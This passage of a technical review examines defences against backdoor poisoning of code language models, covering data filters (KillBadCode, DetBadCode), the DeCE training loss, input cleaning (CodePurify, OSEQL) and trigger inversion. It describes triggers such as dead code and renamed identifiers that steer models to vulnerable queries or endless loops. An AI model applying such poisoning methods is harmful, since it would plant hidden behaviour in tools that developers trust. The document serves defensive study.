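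| Defect detection, fixed token in a name | 3.81% | 96.42% | 21% |
| Defect detection, renamed variable | 23.43% | 77.56% | 4% |

The first row can't be right, because a filter that wrongly flags some clean samples can't have 100% precision. In the last row, the filter discards about 5,070 clean functions to remove 219 poisoned ones.

The lost data did little harm on these benchmarks. When Sun and colleagues fine-tuned CodeBERT on the filtered data, its ordinary scores on all four tasks were within 0.3 points of its scores without filtering. The average attack success rate (ASR) fell from 99.24% to 33.53% for defect detection, close to the clean model's 30.82%, and from 100% to 4.00% for clone detection. In code search, the average normalized rank (ANR) of triggered code rose from 5.03 to 55.34, so the trigger no longer moved code up the search results.

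The results for code repair are harder to explain. The average attack success rate (ASR) fell from 100% to 3.82%, but it was still 15.18% when the trigger was a varying token in names. If the filter had removed every poisoned sample, as the reported recall of 100% implies, the retrained model would never have seen the attacker's chosen program and could hardly have written it in 15% of cases. Either some poisoned samples survived or the recall and the ASR come from different runs, so the reported recall deserves some caution, at least in this scenario.

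Sun and colleagues suggest a way to recover some of the clean samples that the filter discarded. The defender trains a model on the filtered data, uses it to predict the labels of the discarded samples, and permanently removes only those whose predicted label differs from the listed one. They report that this reduced the FPR, but give no figures. The method looks risky for defect detection, because the retrained detector still labels about a third of triggered defective functions as sound, which is the attacker's label. The defender could therefore put about a third of the poisoned samples back into the training data.

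### Why a simple model works better than a large one

CodeBERT and CodeLlama predict code far better than a 4-gram model does, so one might expect them to be better at finding triggers. Sun and colleagues found the opposite when they used each model to score the defect-detection data:

| Scoring model | FPR | Recall | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-gram model | 3.81% | 100% | 20 minutes |
| CodeBERT | 65.24% | 59.87% | 6 hours 33 minutes |
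| CodeLlama | 92.87% | 100% | 21 hours 18 minutes |

CodeLlama's perfect recall is uninformative because it flagged almost the whole dataset. Sun and colleagues explain that a 4-gram model predicts each token from only the previous three. The trigger does not appear in the clean code used to train the model, so cross-entropy rises sharply where the trigger is inserted. CodeBERT and CodeLlama use the whole function as context, so an inserted token affects their predictions less.

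Their values for individual tokens fit this explanation. With CodeBERT, the trigger token's value was only 0.0009, while the ordinary token `Context` had the highest value, 0.0038. But the models differ in training data as well as type. The 4-gram model was trained only on a small set of 2,000 clean snippets, whereas CodeBERT and CodeLlama were pretrained on huge amounts of public code, which may have included the trigger token or something like it. Training a small neural model on the same 2,000 snippets would show how much each factor matters.

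The choice of tokenizer matters just as much. KillBadCode normally uses CodeLlama's tokenizer. With CodeBERT's, its average recall for defect detection fell from 100% to 8.37%, with a false positive rate of 14.53%, which is worse than discarding samples at random. Sun and colleagues say that CodeBERT's tokenizer splits code into larger pieces and so may miss small triggers.

This explanation would make sense for a trigger inside a longer name, because the tokenizer may join the trigger to different neighbouring letters in each function, spreading its total over many tokens. It is less convincing for inserted statements, which stand apart from other names. Yet recall fell to 8.31% for the fixed statement and 5.71% for the random one, so the tokenizer must also affect the method in some other way.

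The n-gram size and the number of tokens selected had clearer effects. Sun and colleagues tried models from 2-grams to 6-grams and got the best recall and false positive rate with 4-grams. Selecting ten tokens was enough for full recall, and selecting more only raised the false positive rate. They could measure these effects because they knew which samples were poisoned, but a defender has to trust that the same settings will suit an unknown trigger.

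The method worked well with different poisoning rates and amounts of data, but Sun and colleagues tested this only on code repair with a fixed token, the scenario with the lowest FPR. Recall stayed at 100% at poisoning rates from 1% to 50%, while the FPR rose from 1.25% to 6.25%. Checking only 1,000 functions instead of the whole dataset made almost no difference.

### Dependence on clean code

KillBadCode works only if the defender has some clean code. Sun and colleagues varied the amount and found that recall and the false positive rate stopped improving at about 2,000 snippets. The results hardly varied across three random selections of snippets.

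Naturalness is partly specific to a project, so a model trained on clean code from elsewhere might flag ordinary functions as suspicious. Sun and colleagues tested this for clone detection by training the 4-gram model on Java functions from a different dataset. The false positive rate rose from 2.50% to 3.81%, and recall stayed at 100%. The increase is small, but both datasets consist of public Java code. A company with unusual coding conventions might wrongly discard more of its own functions if it trained the model on public code.

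The clean snippets used to train the 4-gram model must not include poisoned ones. Yuan and colleagues added poisoned snippets to this set for the code-repair task. Recall fell from 100% to 0.11% when 0.5% of the set was poisoned, which is only ten snippets in a set of 2,000, and was 0.21% when 1% was poisoned. The model had learned the trigger as a normal part of code, so deleting the trigger no longer made a function look more natural.

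This is difficult for a defender who gathers both sets from the same public repositories. Yuan and colleagues recommend taking the snippets from well-known benchmarks and checking some of them by hand. They also suggest splitting the snippets into several groups, training a model on each and comparing the lists of suspected tokens. A group that produces a very different list may be contaminated. Yuan and colleagues present these steps as practical precautions and do not report testing them.

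### Reducing the false positives

Yuan and colleagues also extended KillBadCode with two checks that spare some of the clean samples. They call the new version DetBadCode.

The first check uses the labels. A trigger for a defect detector appears mostly in functions labelled "not defective", because the attacker gave them that label. An innocent token that happens to be hard to predict should be more evenly distributed. For each of the ten suspected tokens, DetBadCode calculates the log of the ratio between its frequencies under the two labels:

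$$\text{NFR}(t) = \log\frac{P(t \mid 0)}{P(t \mid 1)}$$

It combines this with a second measure of how much the distributions differ, and keeps a token on the list only if its bias is at least three standard deviations from the norm.

In the second check, DetBadCode examines each function that contains a token still on the list and tests whether the token can be removed without changing the meaning of a name or stopping the program from compiling. This is usually possible for a token that an attacker added to a name, but not for a word that forms the core of the name. DetBadCode keeps a function if none of its suspicious tokens can be removed.

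Yuan and colleagues tested the new version on the three strategies that had caused the most false positives. Recall remained at 100%. For random dead statements in defect detection, the FPR fell from 14.88% to 2.04%, so the method discarded about two clean functions for every poisoned one instead of about fifteen. For renamed variables, the FPR fell only from 23.43% to 14.41%, so it still discarded about fourteen clean functions for every poisoned one. The checks added 3 to 12 minutes to the running time.

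Most of the improvement comes from the first check, which uses the labels. In clone detection, the average FPR for the three strategies was 13.32% without either check, 12.53% with only the second, 7.14% with only the first and 6.37% with both. The gains were smaller in code search, where the average fell from 8.79% to 6.46%, and in code repair, where it fell from 2.63% to 1.97%. Neither of these two tasks has fixed class labels, so the first check probably has less information to use.

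They also tested DetBadCode on Devign with a harder kind of trigger, statements that a language model writes to suit the surrounding code. CodeDetector's recall fell to 40.8% on this kind of trigger in its developers' tests. DetBadCode caught 94.22% of the poisoned samples, which would leave about 13 of 219 in the dataset, but its FPR was 23.52%. Yuan and colleagues report an ASR of 97.66% for a CodeBERT model fine-tuned on this dataset, but they don't make clear whether they had filtered the data first. If they had, the remaining poisoned samples were enough to preserve the backdoor.

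Both versions look for individual tokens in the code itself, so neither can find a trigger in a comment. Yuan and colleagues also expect DetBadCode to do worse against attackers who change the style or structure of the code without inserting anything, since such changes may leave no unusual token.

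## Changing the training loss so that the backdoor is not learned

Even a good filter can miss a few poisoned samples, and most filters discard clean ones too. Guang Yang, Yu Zhou and colleagues introduced the loss function DeCE (Deceptive Cross-Entropy) for code models in *Defending Code Language Models against Backdoor Attacks with Deceptive Cross-Entropy Loss*. DeCE lets the defender keep all the data and limits how much the model learns from the poisoned samples. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) had already proposed training a clean model directly on poisoned data.

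Yang and Zhou work at Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, which is separate from Nanjing University. Some of their co-authors work there too, and the others are at Nantong University, Monash University, Singapore Management University and Birkbeck, University of London. They posted a preprint in July 2024, and *ACM Transactions on Software Engineering and Methodology* published the final version in its February 2026 issue. They assume that the attacker can supply poisoned data but can't change the training procedure, and that the defender can change any part of it.

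### Early learning

Yang and colleagues first used standard training to fit several models to poisoned data. After each epoch (one pass through the training data), they measured output quality on clean inputs and the attack success rate (ASR) on triggered ones. The trigger had little effect at first, then began to work quite suddenly. When they poisoned Lyra, a small dataset for code generation, the ASR could reach nearly 90% by the third epoch. The BLEU score on clean inputs stayed flat throughout, so the change could not be seen from that score.

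They call this "early learning", a term from research on training with wrong labels. A model first learns the patterns that most of the data share, and only later the rarer link between the trigger and the attacker's output. CodeT5's internal representations of inputs with and without the trigger were much the same before training and after training on clean data, but clearly separate after training on poisoned data. Spectral signatures and activation clustering look for this separation.

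Poisoning slightly more of the data can also raise the ASR sharply. When the attacker changed function names in the code-repair data, CodeT5's ASR rose from 0.04% with 0.1% of the samples poisoned (about 47) to 99.24% with 0.5% poisoned (about 233).

A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure the attack success rate (ASR), and so can't tell when to stop training to keep the backdoor from forming. DeCE is meant to let training continue while keeping the model in something like its early state, before it learns the backdoor.

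### The loss function

A model that writes code produces one token at a time, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. At position *t* of the output, the ordinary cross-entropy loss is

$$\ell_{\text{CE}}(t) = -\sum_{i=1}^{V} y_{ti}\,\log p_{ti}$$

Here *V* is the size of the vocabulary, and the loss for a whole sample is the average over all positions. The label *y*ₜᵢ is 1 if token *i* is the one listed at position *t* in the training data, and 0 otherwise. The model's probability for that token is *p*ₜᵢ. DeCE has the same form but replaces both the labels and the probabilities:

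$$\ell_{\text{DeCE}}(t) = -\sum_{i=1}^{V} y'_{ti}\,\log p'_{ti}$$

$$p' = \alpha^{\text{epoch}}\,p + (1-\alpha^{\text{epoch}})\,y' \qquad\qquad y' = (1-\epsilon)\,y + \frac{\epsilon}{V}$$

α is slightly below 1 (0.99 by default), and "epoch" is the number of the current pass through the data. The formula for *p*′ mixes part of the label into the model's prediction. This mixture is the "deceptive" distribution. The loss compares the label with a prediction that already contains some of the label, so the model appears less wrong than it is. The label's share grows with every epoch, from 1% in epoch 1 to 18% in epoch 20.

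Suppose the model gives a listed token a probability of 0.001 in epoch 20. If we ignore label smoothing, *p*′ is about 0.18, and the token's loss is 1.7 instead of 6.9.

The formula for *y*′ is label smoothing, a common way to reduce overconfidence. With ε at its default of 0.1, it takes a tenth of the weight from the listed token and spreads it evenly over the whole vocabulary. Pushing the listed token's probability to 1 then no longer minimises the loss.

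### The effect on the gradient

Training changes the weights in proportion to the gradient of the loss, so a sample with a larger gradient has more influence. For a listed token with probability *p*, the two gradients as Yang and colleagues give them are

$$\text{CE:}\;\; -\frac{1}{p}\,\nabla_\theta \qquad\qquad \text{DeCE:}\;\; -\frac{\alpha^{\text{epoch}}}{\alpha^{\text{epoch}}\,p + 1 - \alpha^{\text{epoch}}}\,\nabla_\theta$$

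where ∇θ stands for the way *p* depends on the weights. The DeCE formula leaves out label smoothing. With ordinary cross-entropy, the factor grows without limit as *p* approaches zero. This is the situation at the start of a poisoned output, because a model that has not learned the backdoor gives the attacker's code a very low probability. With DeCE the factor can't exceed α^epoch / (1 − α^epoch). These are its sizes when α is 0.99:

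| Probability of the listed token | Cross-entropy | DeCE, epoch 1 | DeCE, epoch 10 | DeCE, epoch 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 90 | 9.4 | 4.5 |
| approaching 0 | no limit | 99 | 9.5 | 4.5 |

Tokens that the model already predicts well keep nearly all their influence, while very unlikely ones lose most of theirs.

The claim that cross-entropy has an unlimited gradient needs a qualification, though. A network computes a raw score for each token, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. For the listed token's raw score, the factor 1/*p* cancels out, and the gradient of ordinary cross-entropy has size 1 − *p*, which is never more than 1. DeCE multiplies this by

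$$\frac{\alpha^{\text{epoch}}\,p}{\alpha^{\text{epoch}}\,p + 1 - \alpha^{\text{epoch}}}$$

which approaches zero as *p* does. So DeCE does more than cap an excessive gradient. It almost removes the influence of any token that the model considers sufficiently unlikely. The influence falls by half at a probability of about 1% in epoch 1, 11% in epoch 10 and 22% in epoch 20. This would explain why the method can work from the start of training, and also why it might do harm, since a correct but unusual token loses influence in the same way as a malicious one.

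### Results

The main experiments used five models: CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT (125 million parameters each), CodeT5 and CodeT5p (220 million each) and CodeGen (350 million). Two datasets, Lyra (Python) and Pisces (Java), were for code generation. Both pair English descriptions with programs that contain database queries, and each has only 1,600 training samples. The third dataset, Bugs2Fix, was for code repair.

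Yang and colleagues poisoned 1%, 2% or 5% of Lyra and Pisces, and 0.1%, 0.5% or 1% of Bugs2Fix. They tested the defences at the highest rate for each dataset. In the generation tasks, the trigger was a word inserted once or three times, or a particular sentence structure. In code repair, it was a changed function name, dead code, or variable names adapted to each program. The target output was a database query with a security hole or a program with an endless loop. They counted an attack as successful if the output contained the malicious code, so a clean model's ASR would be about zero.

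They compared DeCE with four other defences that act before or during training:

- BKI (backdoor keyword identification) looks for tokens with an unusually strong influence on the model, removes the samples that contain them and retrains.
- In-trust loss adjusts how much the training relies on each label.
- GCE (generalized cross-entropy) is a loss function designed for data with wrong labels.
- Moderate-fitting lowers the learning rate or the model's capacity, so that it fits the data less closely.

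Three of the 45 combinations of model, dataset and trigger show how much the results varied:

| Defence | CodeBERT, Lyra, one inserted word: BLEU | ASR | CodeT5p, Lyra, one inserted word: BLEU | ASR | CodeT5, Bugs2Fix, dead code: BLEU | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.84 | 18.18% | 75.81 | 97.58% | 71.50 | 98.82% |
| BKI | 59.79 | 67.27% | 76.02 | 96.97% | 72.28 | 82.19% |
| In-trust | 41.96 | 7.88% | 75.57 | 98.79% | 72.01 | 99.09% |
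| GCE | 55.43 | 0.61% | 75.22 | 0% | 71.13 | 91.04% |
| Moderate-fitting | 33.74 | 0% | 72.91 | 0.61% | 72.96 | 92.91% |
| DeCE | 55.86 | 0% | 75.52 | 0% | 73.54 | 0.05% |

DeCE reduced the ASR to 0% in 43 of the 45 combinations and to 0.05% in the other two. Averaged over the three datasets, BLEU changed by −1.2 to +3.3 points compared with the undefended models. The largest single drop was 3.7 points, for CodeT5 on Lyra.

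CodeBERT scored about 55.8 BLEU on Lyra both with and without DeCE, but 60.64 when trained on clean data. DeCE therefore removed the backdoor without restoring the lost quality. It's unclear how much of that loss the poison caused, because CodeBERT scored only 45.42 with 2% of Lyra poisoned, ten points lower than with 5%. All runs used one random seed, and differences of a few BLEU points on this dataset may be due to chance. CodeT5p on Lyra is a better test, because the attack was much stronger and the scores were more stable.

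BKI raised the attack's success rate on CodeBERT from 18.18% to 67.27%. Yang and colleagues suggest that it removed clean samples by mistake and so increased the poisoned share of the data.

GCE often came close to DeCE. It brought the ASR below 1% in 32 of the 45 combinations, and for CodeT5p it nearly matched DeCE except when the trigger was dead code. With that trigger, the ASR was still 96.29% for CodeT5p and 91.04% for CodeT5. GCE was also less reliable for CodeGen, where the ASR ranged from 0% to 28.56%. In some cases GCE stopped the backdoor but sharply lowered BLEU. CodeT5's score on Lyra, for example, fell from 74.72 to 56.95 in the test with one inserted word. The researchers ran the baselines using the baselines' published code, and a different setting might have narrowed the gap.

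On CodeHarmony, a larger code-generation dataset, the defence did not completely remove the backdoor, but it reduced CodeGen's ASR on the HumanEval programming problems from 98.78% to 2.44%. The defended model solved 19.51% of the problems at the first attempt, compared with 18.90% for a clean model. This is stronger evidence of preserved quality than BLEU, because HumanEval runs the generated programs. The paper gives the poisoning rate for this experiment as 1%, 5% and 10% in different places.

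DeCE also reduced the ASR to 0% for two classification tasks. One was detecting code smells, which are signs of poor design, and the models were about 85% accurate at it. An ASR of exactly zero is surprising at that accuracy, because a classifier's ordinary errors normally keep its ASR above zero. Perhaps none of the errors produced the attacker's target label, or the calculation excluded them.

Yang and colleagues also propose combining DeCE with defences that clean the input, but their results offer little support for this. Adding ONION to DeCE lowered CodeT5p's BLEU on Lyra from 75.52 to 67.61, and the ASR was already zero with DeCE alone.

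### Choosing the settings

Yang and colleagues recommend an α between 0.985 and 0.995 and an ε of 0.05 or 0.1. In their tests on Lyra, raising α increased both BLEU and the ASR. A real defender can measure BLEU but not the ASR, and tuning α for the best BLEU score would push it towards 1, where the mixing stops and the protection disappears.

Setting ε to zero reduced BLEU to zero. The researchers attribute this to vanishing gradients, which are too small for the model to learn from. But with α at 0.99, the gradients in the table above are still sizeable after 20 epochs, so the cause may be a numerical problem, such as taking the logarithm of a probability that the computer has rounded to zero.

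The right α also depends on the size of the dataset, because the formula uses the number of epochs. The models trained for 20 epochs on Lyra but only two on Bugs2Fix. With 12 samples per update, one epoch is about 133 updates on Lyra and 3,890 on Bugs2Fix. A backdoor that takes three epochs to form on Lyra needs about 400 updates, and training on Bugs2Fix reaches that number early in the first epoch, when DeCE restricts the gradient least. DeCE still worked on Bugs2Fix, but a defender with a much larger dataset can't assume that the same α will work.

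DeCE performed poorly in a test by another team. *GUARD* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2025) used it as a baseline for their own defence, developed at Nanjing University. The attacked model writes reasoning steps for a code generator to follow, and the attack used a trigger adapted to each prompt. With 6% of the data poisoned, DeCE lowered the ASR on one test set only from 72.73% to 68.18%, while BLEU fell from 49.08 to 16.50.

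The small fall in the ASR is weak evidence, because both percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 22 and the difference may be a single input. The sharp fall in BLEU is stronger evidence, because it happened on both test sets and at both poisoning rates. METEOR, which gives more credit for including the right content, fell much less, from 38.37 to 32.46, so the model may have written mostly correct steps along with a lot of superfluous text. Jin and colleagues do not list their values for α and ε, so unsuitable settings could be responsible.

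### Who can use it

Yang and colleagues motivate their work partly by the example of small companies that upload their data to a commercial platform for fine-tuning. Customers of such platforms usually can't replace the loss function, so the platform itself would have to offer DeCE.

DeCE also can't repair a downloaded model. The loss limits what a model learns from new samples, and a backdoor already in the weights doesn't depend on those samples. Training with DeCE also doesn't reveal whether the data was poisoned, so the defender can't warn others who use the same dataset.

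Defenders don't know whether their data is poisoned, so they would often use DeCE on clean data, where it seems to do little harm. When Chen and colleagues trained CodeBERT this way, accuracy in defect detection rose from 61.3% to 63.7%, but the share of code repairs that exactly matched the reference fell from 15.2% to 14.4%. The defect detector also became more vulnerable to a trigger-like weakness that nobody had planted.

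## Finding and replacing triggers in incoming code

Someone who receives a finished model can still check each piece of code before giving it to the model. In *CodePurify*, Mu, Wang and colleagues (2024) proposed a method that looks for a likely trigger in the input and replaces it with ordinary code, without changing the model. Mu and Wang work at the Institute of Software of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and their co-authors include researchers at Beihang University and York University in Canada.

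These defences assume the defender can query the model but knows nothing about its training. The model has to return its confidence as well as its answer, and the defender needs some correctly labelled clean samples.

### How CodePurify works

In a poisoned function, hiding the trigger usually changes the model's confidence sharply, while hiding anything else makes little difference. In a clean function the model relies on many parts of the code, so the changes are spread more evenly. CodePurify uses this contrast as follows:

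1. Parse the function and list its elements, which are its distinct identifiers and its complete statements. A loop that runs over several lines counts as one statement.
2. Make a masked copy of the function for each element. For an identifier, replace every occurrence with mask tokens. For a statement, keep reserved words such as `return` and mask everything else.
3. Run the suspect model *M* on the original code *X* to get its prediction *Y*. Then measure how much its confidence in *Y* changes for each masked copy. This is the element's suspicion score:

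$$I_i = \big|\,M(X)[Y] - M(X_i^{\text{masked}})[Y]\,\big|$$

4. Turn the scores into a distribution with the softmax function and compute its entropy:

$$P_i = \frac{e^{I_i}}{\sum_j e^{I_j}} \qquad\qquad H(X) = -\sum_i P_i \log P_i$$

5. If *H* is below a threshold *t*, treat the function as poisoned. A masked language model, CodeBERT in the experiments, fills in the element with the highest score, and the suspect model makes a new prediction from the result. Otherwise, keep the original prediction.

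Entropy is highest when all the scores are equal and falls as one score grows larger than the rest. For code repair, where the output is a whole program, the confidence in step 3 is the average probability of the output's tokens.

Mu and colleagues replace the suspicious element instead of deleting it, because deleting a variable name, for example, could stop the program from compiling.

### A problem with the suggested threshold

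Mu and colleagues recommend an entropy threshold of 0.1 for defenders who have no clean samples to tune on, but the formula they print can't produce a value that low.

Their own example shows why. It is a C function with six statements, one of which is the trigger. Masking the trigger changes the confidence by 0.68 and flips the prediction, while masking any of the other five has a tiny effect. If we treat those five scores as zero, the trigger's share of the distribution is

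$$P_1 = \frac{e^{0.68}}{e^{0.68} + 5} = \frac{1.97}{6.97} = 0.28$$

and each of the others gets 0.14. The entropy is 1.75 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). Six equal scores, the pattern expected of perfectly clean code, would give 1.79.

The softmax function flattens the differences because the scores lie between 0 and 1, so no element can have more than *e* (about 2.7) times the weight of another. With two elements and the most extreme scores, 1 and 0, the entropy is still 0.58 nats, and the minimum rises with more elements. A threshold of 0.1 would therefore never flag a function with two or more elements.

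Tuning the threshold would not solve the problem. For a function with *n* elements, the entropy always lies within about 0.12 nats of its maximum, ln *n*. A seventh element raises that maximum by 0.15 nats, so the size of the function affects the entropy more than the pattern of the scores does. A clean function with five elements can't have an entropy above 1.61 nats and would look more suspicious than the poisoned example. These figures follow from the paper's formula, but the paper does not give them.

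It also contains no other normalisation and no link to code. One natural alternative is to divide each score by the sum of the scores. The example would then fall below 0.1 if each of the five harmless statements changed the confidence by about 0.002 or less.

The results on clean inputs also suggest that the printed rule differs from the one used in the experiments. Mu and colleagues report that accuracy on these inputs rises as the threshold *t* increases. Under the printed rule, raising *t* makes CodePurify alter more inputs, which should lower accuracy or leave it unchanged.

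The main results don't depend on the value 0.1, because the researchers set each threshold from the entropies of clean validation samples, based on what percentage of these they were willing to alter, which they don't state. But the results do depend on a working entropy test. In code repair, replacing an element in every input lowered BLEU by 25% for CodeBERT and 32% for CodeT5, while the full method lowered it by less than 0.2 points and still stopped almost all attacks. The test must have separated triggered from clean inputs very well, which the printed formula could hardly do. The experiments probably used a different formula, which anyone rebuilding CodePurify from the paper will have to work out.

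### Results

The tests covered 48 scenarios: three tasks, two models, four kinds of trigger and poisoning rates of 1% and 5%. Three of the triggers were forms of dead code and the fourth was a renamed identifier. CodePurify, OSEQL and ONION checked inputs while the model was in use. Spectral signatures and activation clustering filtered the training data beforehand. These are the average attack success rates (ASR):

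| Task and model | No defence | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | ONION | OSEQL | CodePurify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect detection, CodeBERT | 99.92% | 65.48% | 69.37% | 74.45% | 63.84% | 44.24% |
| Defect detection, CodeT5 | 99.10% | 69.41% | 84.59% | 64.21% | 74.82% | 4.32% |
| Clone detection, CodeBERT | 100% | 100% | 90.99% | 96.66% | 57.28% | 17.98% |
| Clone detection, CodeT5 | 100% | 100% | 80.74% | 95.55% | 57.34% | 16.86% |
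| Code repair, CodeBERT | 99.53% | 74.89% | 14.60% | 47.62% | n/a | 2.39% |
| Code repair, CodeT5 | 98.97% | 72.96% | 14.68% | 59.70% | n/a | 2.56% |

CodePurify has the lowest average in every row. The abstract gives its lead over the best alternative as "at least 40%, 40%, and 12%" for the three tasks, but these figures are percentage-point averages across the two models. For defect detection, the lead was 60 points with CodeT5 and only 20 with CodeBERT.

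The result for clone detection is weaker than a comparison with the other defences suggests. About one in six triggered pairs still received the attacker's label. Sun and colleagues measured an attack success rate of only 1.61% on a clean CodeBERT clone detector, so the backdoor probably caused most of the remaining successes.

In defect detection, CodeBERT's 44% compares with about 31% for the clean detector that Sun and colleagues tested, so CodePurify removed most of the backdoor's effect but perhaps not all. CodeT5's 4.32% is suspiciously low. After cleaning, the model labelled about 96% of the defective functions as defective, although it was right on only 59.56% of ordinary inputs. If it did equally well on defective functions without triggers, it must have mislabelled about 71% of the sound ones. Either this model strongly favours the label "defective", or the replacement code pushes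 it towards that label. Mu and colleagues don't report how it judged the same functions without triggers, which would distinguish the two explanations.

In code repair, activation clustering usually did better than its average. It reduced the ASR below 2% in 12 of the 16 scenarios, sometimes further than CodePurify did. But it left the ASR above 97% for both models when the trigger was a random statement and the poisoning rate was 1%. With CodePurify, the ASR never exceeded 6% in this task.

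CodePurify only slightly reduced performance on clean inputs. Accuracy fell by 0.23 points for CodeBERT and 0.98 for CodeT5 in defect detection, and by 0.31 and 1.49 points in clone detection. ONION, by comparison, lowered CodeBERT's BLEU score in code repair from 83.29 to 47.76.

Mu and colleagues also tested the two kinds of masking separately. Without statement masking, the defence became much weaker against dead code, and without identifier masking it was almost useless against renaming. They suggest that a defender who knows which attack to expect could use only one kind of masking to preserve more accuracy on clean inputs. But they reverse the two variants in their advice, recommending identifier-only masking against inserted statements, where their own results show that it performs badly.

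### The cost of checking every input

A filter costs time once, before training, whereas an input check costs time whenever anyone uses the model. *On Trojan Signatures in Large Language Models of Code* (2024) notes that ONION and OSEQL need no access to a model's weights but require several model calls per input. CodePurify also needs one call for each masked copy. Mu and colleagues measured these average times per input:

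| Task | No defence | CodePurify | OSEQL | ONION |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect detection | 0.01 s | 0.21 s | 0.45 s | 2.47 s |
| Clone detection | 0.02 s | 0.23 s | 1.07 s | 1.86 s |
| Code repair | 0.34 s | 0.82 s | n/a | 1.98 s |

CodePurify checks a single function in a fraction of a second, but scanning a million functions for defects would take about 58 hours with it, compared with about three without it. Filtering the defect-detection data and retraining took one hour, and CodePurify adds more time than that after about 18,000 functions. Processing the masked copies in batches would reduce the extra time.

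CodePurify slows the model least in code repair, by a factor of about 2.4, compared with 21 in defect detection. This is probably because the model writes its output one token at a time but can score an existing output in a single pass.

### OSEQL

Hussain, Rabin and colleagues had already used a similar idea in OSEQL, which they presented in *Occlusion-based Detection of Trojan-triggering Inputs in Large Language Models of Code* (2023). Despite the title, the models they tested have only 110 to 256 million parameters. The team is from the University of Houston, the University of California, Davis, and North Carolina State University.

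OSEQL deletes each line in turn and looks for outliers among the model's new predictions and confidence scores. One of its three outlier tests flags any value that is more than 1.5 times the interquartile range (the distance between the first and third quartiles) below the first quartile or above the third. OSEQL keeps only outliers that reverse the original prediction and reports the line with the largest effect. A person then decides whether that line is a trigger, for instance by checking whether the program uses it anywhere.

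The paper's introduction gives an average F1 score of 77.5%, which is close to the average of 78% for defect detection alone. The average for clone detection was 72%.

These scores combine nearly perfect recall with a great many false alarms. Recall was high partly because of how the test was designed. Every trigger was a single line of dead code, and the researchers used only triggered inputs that had changed the model's prediction, so deleting that line always restored the original function and prediction. OSEQL could miss the trigger only if the outlier test failed to flag it or another line had a larger effect.

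On clean inputs, OSEQL raised false alarms for 55% of the functions in defect detection and 75% of the pairs in clone detection. Many of the alarms in the C functions were for lines containing only a curly brace, because removing such a line breaks the program's syntax. When Hussain and colleagues ignored these, the defect-detection rate fell from about 69% to about 41%, according to their counts. The 55% is the average of these two rates.

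The test sets also contained roughly equal numbers of triggered and clean inputs. If only one function in a thousand contained a trigger, a reviewer would get about 410 false alarms for every correct one, even with the correction for braces.

OSEQL performed worse when Mu and colleagues used it as an automatic defence, without a reviewer. It left the ASR for renamed identifiers at 88% or higher in both tasks. This is expected, because OSEQL deletes lines and a renamed variable usually appears on several. It beat CodePurify in four of the 32 classification scenarios, all with dead code, but lowered CodeT5's accuracy in defect detection from 60.54% to 52.27%. OSEQL reports a line only if removing it reverses the model's prediction, so removing a wrongly reported line always changes the prediction.

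OSEQL protects only classification models, while CodePurify can also protect models that write code. *Semantic Consensus Decoding* is a later defence for models that write Verilog, a hardware description language. It works while the model is in use.

### What cleaning the input cannot do

CodePurify replaces only the element with the highest score, and so assumes that one identifier or statement carries the whole trigger. If the trigger is spread over several elements, masking one may leave enough to activate the backdoor, in which case the confidence hardly changes and no element stands out. *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models* reports that rewriting code with a language model disrupted an average of 63% of triggers based on coding style, compared with about 97% of inserted ones.

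The assumption can fail even for a single inserted statement. If the statement contains an invented name, masking either the name or the whole statement may disable the trigger, so both elements may get high scores. If those scores are equal, the entropy is at least 0.69 nats, even with the alternative normalisation that divides by the sum of the scores.

CodePurify could also mistake a genuine flaw for a trigger. A good defect detector should react strongly to the one statement that makes a function unsafe, so masking that statement would produce the same concentrated scores as masking a trigger. CodePurify might then replace the flaw with harmless code, causing the model to classify the function as safe. The small loss of accuracy on clean inputs suggests that this was rare in the experiments, but those detectors were right only about 60% of the time, and the problem could be more serious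 with a more accurate detector.

Chen and colleagues (2026) class CodePurify as input detection, which they distinguish from defences that eliminate the backdoor. They found it unreliable against trigger-like weaknesses that nobody had planted. Cleaning the input doesn't change the model's weights, so every application that uses the model needs its own check, and anyone who copies the model without the check gets a working backdoor.

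Input checks also can't show in advance that a downloaded model is safe, because they can't detect a trigger until someone submits one. An alarm doesn't prove that the model has a backdoor, because these methods also flag clean code.

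## Reconstructing the trigger from the model

A defender with access to a model's weights can estimate an attacker's trigger before anyone submits it, by searching for a sequence of tokens that forces the model to give one particular output. Researchers call this trigger inversion. Sun and colleagues applied it to code models in EliBadCode, published in the proceedings of the 2025 conference on the Foundations of Software Engineering (FSE).

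### The inversion loss

The defender doesn't know the attacker's target, so the search tries every label in turn. For a label *y*, it looks for the token sequence *t* that minimises

$$L_{\text{inv}}(t, y) = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim X'}\,\ell(f_{\theta^*}(s \oplus t),\,y)$$

Here *X*′ is a small set of clean samples, *s* ⊕ *t* is a sample with *t* inserted, and ℓ is the same cross-entropy loss as in training. The loss is low if inserting *t* makes the model assign *y* a high probability for nearly every sample. A loss of 0.01 corresponds to a probability of about 99%, and a loss of 0.69 to 50%.

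This is the second half of the attacker's training objective, used the other way round. The attacker fixed the trigger and adjusted the weights until the loss was close to zero. The defender fixes the weights and adjusts the trigger. A good enough search should therefore reach a very low loss for the attacker's label. Nobody has trained such a shortcut to the other labels, so their best sequences should do much worse. The defender suspects the label *y*\* if

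$$L_{\text{inv}}(t_{y^*}, y^*) \ll L_{\text{inv}}(t_y, y) \quad \text{for every other label } y$$

where *t*ᵧ is the best sequence found for label *y*. For a defect detector, the defender runs two searches. One looks for a name that makes defective functions appear sound, and the other for a name that makes sound functions appear defective. If only the first reaches a loss near zero, the attacker's target is probably "not defective".

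### DBS, the method for text models

Minimising this loss is harder for text and code than for images. A search can improve an image trigger by changing pixel values slightly, but there are no intermediate values between two tokens. *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2022) addresses this problem for text models. Its method, DBS, uses the same inversion loss as EliBadCode and is the main baseline in EliBadCode's tests.

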